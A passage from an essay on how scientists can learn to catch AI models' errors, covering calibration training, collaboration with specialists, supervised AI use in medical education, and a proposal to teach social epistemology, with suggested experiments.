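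This result is understandable. A model that is right 94% of the time and gives well-calibrated probabilities will mostly give figures close to 0 or 100%. A novice who is right 70% of the time should seldom be that sure, but she seems to pick up the model's confidence along with its answers. The hesitant model was trained on human judgements, so its level of certainty was closer to what suited the learners.

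The hesitant group seems to have become more cautious in general, but it did not get clearly better than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells. The caution is still useful, because a scientist who knows she is unsure about a channel can ask a physiologist. Drills with planted errors may also have a limit. The paper cites earlier research in which telling people whether they were right did not improve their calibration, so students might get better at finding errors but remain too sure they had found them all.

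### Working with a specialist

It may be quicker for the zebrafish biologist to find a channel physiologist and a machine learning specialist to work with than to become either. The evidence that such collaboration helps is poor, though people often recommend it. No experiment seems to have tested whether pairing a domain expert with an AI expert catches more AI errors, and the survey of mixed author teams could not separate the effect of collaboration from the kinds of projects that attract it.

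In supervised training, a related arrangement, the learner works alongside a domain expert. Ong and colleagues discuss a study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under senior doctors' supervision for a year. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy also scored higher on critical thinking. But the scores came from questionnaires, and the students were not randomly assigned to supervision, so keener students may have used the tools more and also scored higher for other reasons.

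Medical Brief describes DEFT-AI, a proposed method for such supervision in which the teacher asks the learner, "How do you think the AI got there?" The question makes the learner look for the model's reasons and limits, and a teacher who knows the subject can tell when the reply is nonsense. The question would also suit laboratory meetings, though the proposal is not evidence that the method works.

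Testing pairing would take little new work, because Ma and colleagues have already built a data analysis with planted flaws and asked people to find them. Researchers could give a similar analysis to domain experts paired with machine learning specialists, and to pairs from the same field. The same-field pairs are needed for comparison because two people will usually find more flaws than one, whatever their expertise.

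### Messeri and Crockett's proposal

Messeri and Crockett propose training scientists in the philosophy of science and social epistemology as well as the technical side of AI. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. The zebrafish biologist would learn, for instance, why results from ten research groups that trained models on the same dataset are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and why an accurate prediction can feel like an explanation.

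None of the trials above taught anything like this, so there is no direct evidence that it would change how scientists use AI. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday mechanisms lower after trying to explain them, so a course could get students to notice an illusion of understanding in a few minutes. It is unclear whether they would notice the next one by themselves.

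The weak baselines in fluid dynamics are some evidence against the proposal, because spotting them took knowledge of numerical methods more than skill in judging experts. The Estonian students are also a reason for caution, because a general lesson about why AI makes mistakes could easily lead to general distrust.

However, many of Messeri and Crockett's concerns, such as that scientists will ask a narrower range of questions, are not about errors that anyone could catch in a trial. Training in the philosophy of science might help with these problems even if it didn't make scientists more accurate.

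A university could measure both effects by randomly assigning graduate students to a seminar on social epistemology or to the same number of hours on data leakage and weak baselines. Afterwards, it could give both groups a mix of sound and flawed claims about AI models in their own field and a neighbouring one, count how many of each kind they accept, and compare the research questions they propose a year later.
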